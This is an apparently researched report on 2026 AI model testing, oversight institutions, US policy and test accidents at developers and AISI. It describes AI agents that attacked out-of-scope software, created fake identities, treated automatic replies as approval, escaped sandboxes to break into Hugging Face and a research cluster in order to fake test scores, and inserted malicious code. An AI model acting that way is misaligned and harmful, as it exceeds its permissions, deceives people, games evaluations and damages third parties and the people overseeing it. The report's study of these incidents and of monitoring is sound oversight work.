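AISI then worked with the American security company SpecterOps to build a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated network with up-to-date protections and no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results for two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said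 he had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

Help Net Security lists several reasons for caution: nobody was watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake let the models reach protected machines more easily than intended. Even so, the series shows how fast a test can lose its value. No model could take over the network before April, but AISI had to replace it with a harder one before the end of the year, whereas a drug regulator can use the same liver test for decades.

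### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

In the network tests, AISI told the models to attack and measured whether they could. A second kind of test measures what a model does without being told to attack. AISI ran a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the result on 28 September 2026.

AISI gave the model a security task in a simulation and watched whether it attacked software outside the scope of that task. AISI looked particularly for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in a program that other people will install. The simulation touched no live systems, and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5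 in none.

Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from false accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, but the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

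AISI thought the test's main weakness was that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. A model that detects a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid, or it may behave better because it could be under observation. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thought it "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop such attempts, so the 29.2% figure does not describe the product customers use.

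The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra. In the system card of 3 September, OpenAI called it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both findings may be right, because a model can behave better across thousands of ordinary coding tasks and worse in the rare situation where an attack would help it finish the task.

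The same system card includes less favourable evidence from outside evaluations, which found simulated supply chain attacks and fake identities. But the launch announcement left these evaluations out, as the security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI's fuller account appeared 25 days after the system card.

### Whether a test has changed a release

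OpenAI therefore went ahead with Astra knowing what outside testers had found. No public evidence shows that a CAISI or AISI test has ever stopped or delayed a model's launch. However, the institutes have gotten developers to fix faults.

The clearest American example is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access in 2025 to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on sale when CAISI found them.

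AISI can point to more repairs than CAISI can. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests after AISI tested an earlier version, but it has not said that the test was the reason.

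The US government intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026, though apparently not because of CAISI's test results. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in both decisions and attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company withdrew it, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited launch was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases.

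If that account is right, the government had a technical test and the means to block a model, but did not connect them. At the FDA, the reviewers who analyse a trial also write the recommendation the agency acts on. If officials approve a drug against the reviewers' advice, as they did with aducanumab, outsiders can read the objections.

### CAISI's money, directors and public reports

CAISI receives about $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, while Transformer wrote in July that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Neither account explains its ratio, but by either figure the United States, where most leading developers are based, spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Transformer adds that CAISI has some of the strongest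 technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he started. According to Tom's Hardware, officials were worried about his links with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. According to *Who is Arvind Raman?* in Financial Express, the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation and appointed Raman, the head of CAISI's parent body, as acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

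In June, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials saw the move as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing, and some thought the executive order had directed a new group to do what CAISI already did.

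During the pause, the British institute, AISI, did publish a joint assessment with CAISI in July, but it covered the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anybody could download. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's own reports had stopped, and those reports had still not resumed when the Associated Press wrote about the pause in November.

Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed report on how a model attacked a network could help criminals repeat the attack. This risk seems manageable, since AISI reports success rates, costs and the design of its tests but withholds the working attacks. If CAISI publishes nothing, a developer can choose which government findings to mention in its system card, and no outsider can tell whether CAISI objected to a launch.

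Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that by November officials at CAISI, which had just become CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is credible because it fits an earlier report by The Information, based on a White House official. According to that report, as relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI staff to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the organisation.

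Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more money and attention. Both could happen. Transformer's account of June suggests that officials far from the White House have little say in what the government does about a model. But CAISSI has a small budget, an acting director and no legal protection, so it is badly placed to resist a request to change a result. The FDA's vaccine officials were in a stronger position in October 2020 because companies needed their approval and a law defined their job.

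Developers have asked for a stronger testing body, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the body more money and support. A company benefits from a competent examiner that can find faults before customers do, and it may prefer dealing with one technical office to dealing with several security agencies whose demands are unclear.

### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Politico reported the request, which came from Cairncross's office, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. He called this "our policy with every new frontier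 model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to certain American organisations. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee and pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly described these as the models AISI would not receive.

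The American argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional organisation that holds it before those flaws are fixed adds a risk of leaks. But when testers get only a week or so, making AISI wait for CAISI to finish means that either the developer delays its launch or AISI gets the model too late to influence it. AISI would then have to hurry, even though it has more staff and money than CAISI.

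In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* was more careful, noting that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not among the companies reported to have received the American request. Better evidence of restored access came in December, when OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Neither case shows whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

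When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". EASA could insist on its own review of the 737 MAX because Boeing needed EASA's certificate to sell the aircraft in Europe, but AISI has nothing comparable to withhold.

### Private assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four private organisations that would examine its models and safety work from inside the company. It linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which it accepted independent assessment of its controls. Depending on the task, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with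 four firms*.

Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. To do this, it receives training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI has flagged. METR will carry out an alignment assessment and a monitoring assessment on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

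This is more than either government institute is publicly known to receive. An assessor who follows a model through training can compare versions, find problems that no single checkpoint would show, and avoid having to do all the work in the last week before launch. OpenAI also does not decide the assessors' promotions, so the arrangement avoids the worst feature of Boeing's delegation.

The developer decides whom to admit, what they see and whether to invite them back. The Associated Press makes the same point about independent evaluators generally, and quotes Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asks what role remains for government testing if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Testers may also be limited in what they can publish. Under OpenAI's earlier arrangements with outside testers, assessors signed confidentiality agreements and the company reviewed their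 drafts, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. Such a review can protect trade secrets and correct errors, but it also lets the company argue over the wording.

Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA noticed several of the dangers of MCAS, but the FAA did not hear about them. There is no public information on whether an assessor who finds a comparable fault in an unreleased OpenAI model may report it directly to CAISI or AISI.

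## The thirty-day review of 2026 and the bills to make it compulsory

CAISI's agreements set no public timetable for handing over a model. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. He gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Ten days later the administration used its separate export control powers, and Anthropic took two models out of service. Members of Congress have since proposed a compulsory review.

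### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its cyber security agency, CISA. The departments had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but the order does not mention CAISI.

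Clause (a) required the departments to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the cyber skills of AI models. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark covers only cyber skills, the review would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon. The clause leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with CISA and White House officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, as in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, or deciding which models have passed it, as in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

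Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such tools.

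The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It does so because, if a model can find flaws in widely used software, the government wants banks and utilities to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

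The public may get a model months after the partners do, and its abilities may have grown by then, as Mythos Preview's apparently did between AISI's tests. The order does not provide for a second review before general release.

"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the terms. Nothing happens when the period ends, because the release does not depend on the result. The order therefore needs no default rule like the one in the 1938 drug law.

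The developer's access terms include confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, and precautions against hackers and dishonest insiders. The order left the details to the framework. Under Section 5, nobody can go to court to enforce the order, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or other law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract hackers.

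Under clause (c), Section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws, including the one the administration used against Anthropic.

### From 90 days to 30

The administration had considered a stronger order. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The draft that Trump was due to sign in May gave the government 90 days. According to CBS News, he called off the signing, saying he did not want the government to slow down innovation. The version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days.

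This was still much longer than the week or so that CAISI and AISI had with Anthropic's models before earlier launches. It is also close to the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. But it is optional, unlike the 30-day wait before a first drug trial.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review could leave gaps if large developers declined to take part or the government defined covered models too narrowly. It added that 30 days might not be enough to identify the risks.

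### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

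In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the large companies, which have read the rules. The White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. These developers have particular reason to want the rules in advance, because once they publish a model for anybody to download, they cannot withdraw it if the government objects.

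OpenAI took part in a review before it knew how the public would judge the process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". CBS News noted that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. The framework had not been published by 10 September, and there was no sign of it by early December.

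The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside experts, nobody is in a position to catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants CAISI's parent body, NIST, to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

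The FDA also both sets and applies standards, but it published its criteria for COVID-19 vaccines in advance. With a secret benchmark, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has moved the threshold to catch or spare a particular company's model.

There is some reason to worry about this, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic was suing to overturn that decision when Trump signed the order. Liu's research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the department, since they work under its contracts. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be a simpler improvement, because it would not reveal how the NSA tests a model or how to attack anything.

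### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and Fable 5 to the general public. Fable had similar abilities but stronger safeguards, and it passed suspicious requests to an older model. Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic shut off access to both because the administration had placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology blog Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about.

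American export controls can apply inside the United States. If a company gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, the law may treat this as an export to that person's country. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a Cato Institute analysis, Londoño (2026) explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said the restriction was so complex to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everybody.

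According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the government used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The department can send such a letter without first making a general rule, which would explain how the government could act within days. But Mills writes for a small news site, so the use of a letter is less certain than the use of export controls. Mills says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had issued a rule on weights in January 2025, but the Commerce Department dropped it before companies had to comply.

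Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had given permission to reactivate both models (*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The suspension had lasted about 19 days. Ticong attributed the permission to a cyber review (*White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026). According to Londoño, Anthropic had negotiated privately with the White House, and Fable came back with new safeguards that sent requests to weaker models more often. He complains that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to offer, or what would make them safe enough.

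Anthropic claimed that it had tested the model with government officials before the launch and received assurances that it was safe. Londoño writes that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and that there was no report of an expert evaluation. If both accounts are right, the government gave more weight to a warning from another company than to the official tests.

Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that refuse the voluntary tests to face retaliation. The Fable case supports only part of this. The framework did not exist on 12 June, so Anthropic could not have refused to join it, and the company says it had cooperated with officials. That cooperation did not protect it, and clause (c) did not help because the export controls rested on a different law.

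A developer can therefore refuse the 30-day review without breaking the law, but Mondaq's analysis concludes that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory" because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from security agencies. This pressure would work better if companies that took part could expect to avoid sudden restrictions, but after June they had little reason to expect that.

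The FDA can also impose a clinical hold without warning, but only on grounds listed in the regulations. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the White House's approach worse in some respects, because under a regime set up by Congress the government would have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make the review compulsory. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, which some reports gave as the date of its introduction. According to MeriTalk, the two formally introduced it on 10 November.

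Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, so the review would cover more risks than the one in Trump's order.

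New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the NSA's access as "full". This could mean anything from unlimited queries to direct access to the model's weights, and developers would care a great deal about the difference.

The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend the review once by another 30 days. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

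This default protects a developer from an agency that cannot or will not decide. But it also resembles the 1938 drug law, under which Frances Kelsey relied on restarting the review clock to keep thalidomide off the market. Unless the Commerce Department's regulations let the NSA reject an incomplete submission and restart the period, a developer could supply poor information and wait for the deadline.

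The NSA would also need enough people to do several reviews at once. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released at least four models in September 2026. If all four had needed a review, the NSA would have had to test them at about the same time, and any it did not get to would have been released by default.

The rule on substantial modifications raises a problem familiar from aviation. If the regulations counted every retraining as substantial, the NSA would be reviewing models constantly, but if they set the threshold too high, a developer could, without review, make a series of small changes that together produced a very different model.

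Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has staff with the necessary clearances and long experience of finding software flaws. It also uses some undisclosed flaws to spy on foreign targets, and the bill would give it early access to models that are very good at finding more. Developers and their foreign customers may therefore want assurance that the NSA would use this access only for the review.

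The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

### A larger testing body without a veto

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, issued a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act two days after Trump signed the order. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. This is about ten times CAISI's current budget, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

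Under the draft, CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, although states could still regulate models after deployment.

These changes would give CAISI more staff and make it harder for the White House to move or close it, but developers could still decline its tests.

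### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for stricter rules than either House proposal contains. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he argued Trump's order should go further and require tests for risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios published this on 10 June, two days before the government's controls led Anthropic to shut down its models.

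On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they started training it, when they first used it internally, and before general release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.

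Government agencies or government-licensed private organisations would test the models and audit the companies. Under a clear procedure, the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

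The American AI Security Act would apply just before a model reaches users. That may be too late if the model can do damage while its developer is testing it or using it for research. Amodei's proposal would cover those earlier stages, but officials would have to judge a model still in training, with much less evidence about what it could do.

His most unusual idea is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. The responsible agency could extend the period. If it did nothing, the company could presumably go ahead, so this rule too would depend on the agency being able to spot a problem in time.

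Anthropic is trying a shorter, self-imposed version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making the next one more capable, though it may use it for security and safety research once it has judged internal use safe. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

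Amodei disagrees with the Great American AI Act about state regulation. He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules in many areas. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so that a company that followed every AI regulation could still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic already does some of what he proposes, so a law requiring it might cost Anthropic less than it would cost competitors. But the government could also use the power to block models against Anthropic, and Amodei called for that power again after the government had used a cruder version against him. This makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back rivals.

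Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### A ban on superintelligence, and the next Congress

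Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar promoted their bill again on the day of Amodei's essay, arguing that Congress must outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, officials would not have to decide which safeguards make such a system acceptable, but they would still need testing to recognise one, preferably before a developer had finished building it.

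Hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. They did not go as far as Sanders and Casar, but two of the leading developers were now asking for limits on capability as well as tests.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the outlook may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate. Their leaders have supported legislation on the risks of AI, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs less than eight weeks before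 that date, so they will probably have to reintroduce it.

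## Limited releases and test accidents at AI developers in 2026

No compulsory review was in force in 2026, so developers decided who could use a new model first. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their most capable cyber models in stages. During testing, models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic wanted them to fix important software before attackers caught up. It withheld the whole model from everyone else, rather than restricting particular functions.

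Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. People could not verify, report and repair the flaws as fast as the model found them, so Anthropic began to shift its support towards repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

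Those rules determined who could join, but Anthropic did not say what results the first stage had to produce before the second could begin. It reported how many flaws the partners had found, which measures the benefit, but gave no count of leaks, misuse or unwanted actions by the model. Doctors who use the FDA's expanded access must at least report adverse events. Anthropic also had a reason to hurry regardless of the partners' results, because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

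Anthropic's condition for general release was that safeguards be strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills. On 2 June it wrote that it had not built such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had not named a test that the safeguards must pass, so outsiders could not judge whether they met the condition before the government's export controls interrupted the release. Later versions of Mythos itself stayed restricted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

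### GPT-6 Astra and its alpha testers

OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable. A model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

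On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a small group of "alpha testers" would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Other users would get a version with those functions restricted. When testers tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring software could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its instructions.

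OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it tested Astra, and the test result led to stricter protections. This is closer to a plan fixed beforehand than anything Anthropic published for Glasswing, but it did not cover the stages of access. OpenAI did not say how long the alpha stage would last, what the testers should record, or how many incidents would delay the move to Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and planned to adjust them, so early use would at least show how often they did so. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has a commercial reason to widen access, whatever the alpha testers find.

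At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, although OpenAI had praised Astra for doing so a few weeks earlier. Internal testing had apparently stopped a release, which no CAISI or AISI test is publicly known to have done. But OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and could have released the model anyway. By December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

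### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The largest accident of 2026 mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July, OpenAI was testing it on a set of very hard hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran many agents, which are copies of a model that work through a long task on their own. It meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data.

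OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though not of customer data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

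Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), and some were impossible. These unsolved exercises made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fake a success. OpenAI's scoring software did not make the check they were trying to defeat. OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during the research model's training, and that the training had rewarded it.

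OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations after repairing it. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand why the earlier messages mattered. Similarly, Boeing's delegates had noticed dangers in MCAS, but that information never reached the people who needed it.

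OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI could also have limited the damage by testing in stages. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. If someone had checked the first batch before starting the next, fewer agents could have joined the attack. The clinic that tested TGN1412 made the same mistake when it dosed six men minutes apart.

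### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

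The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging but acknowledged that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run was equally likely to include a break-in, an outside tester who did 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one.

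Even Anthropic's own search was incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. Anthropic found the records only in August, while collecting material for METR. AISI and CAISI had both tested Opus 4.6 before its release in February, but Anthropic did not yet know about the break-in and so could not have warned them.

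### AISI's accident in July

Government testers had an accident too. In July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

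AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full skill. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information they needed. After the accident, AISI decided that staff must justify internet access each time, and began introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

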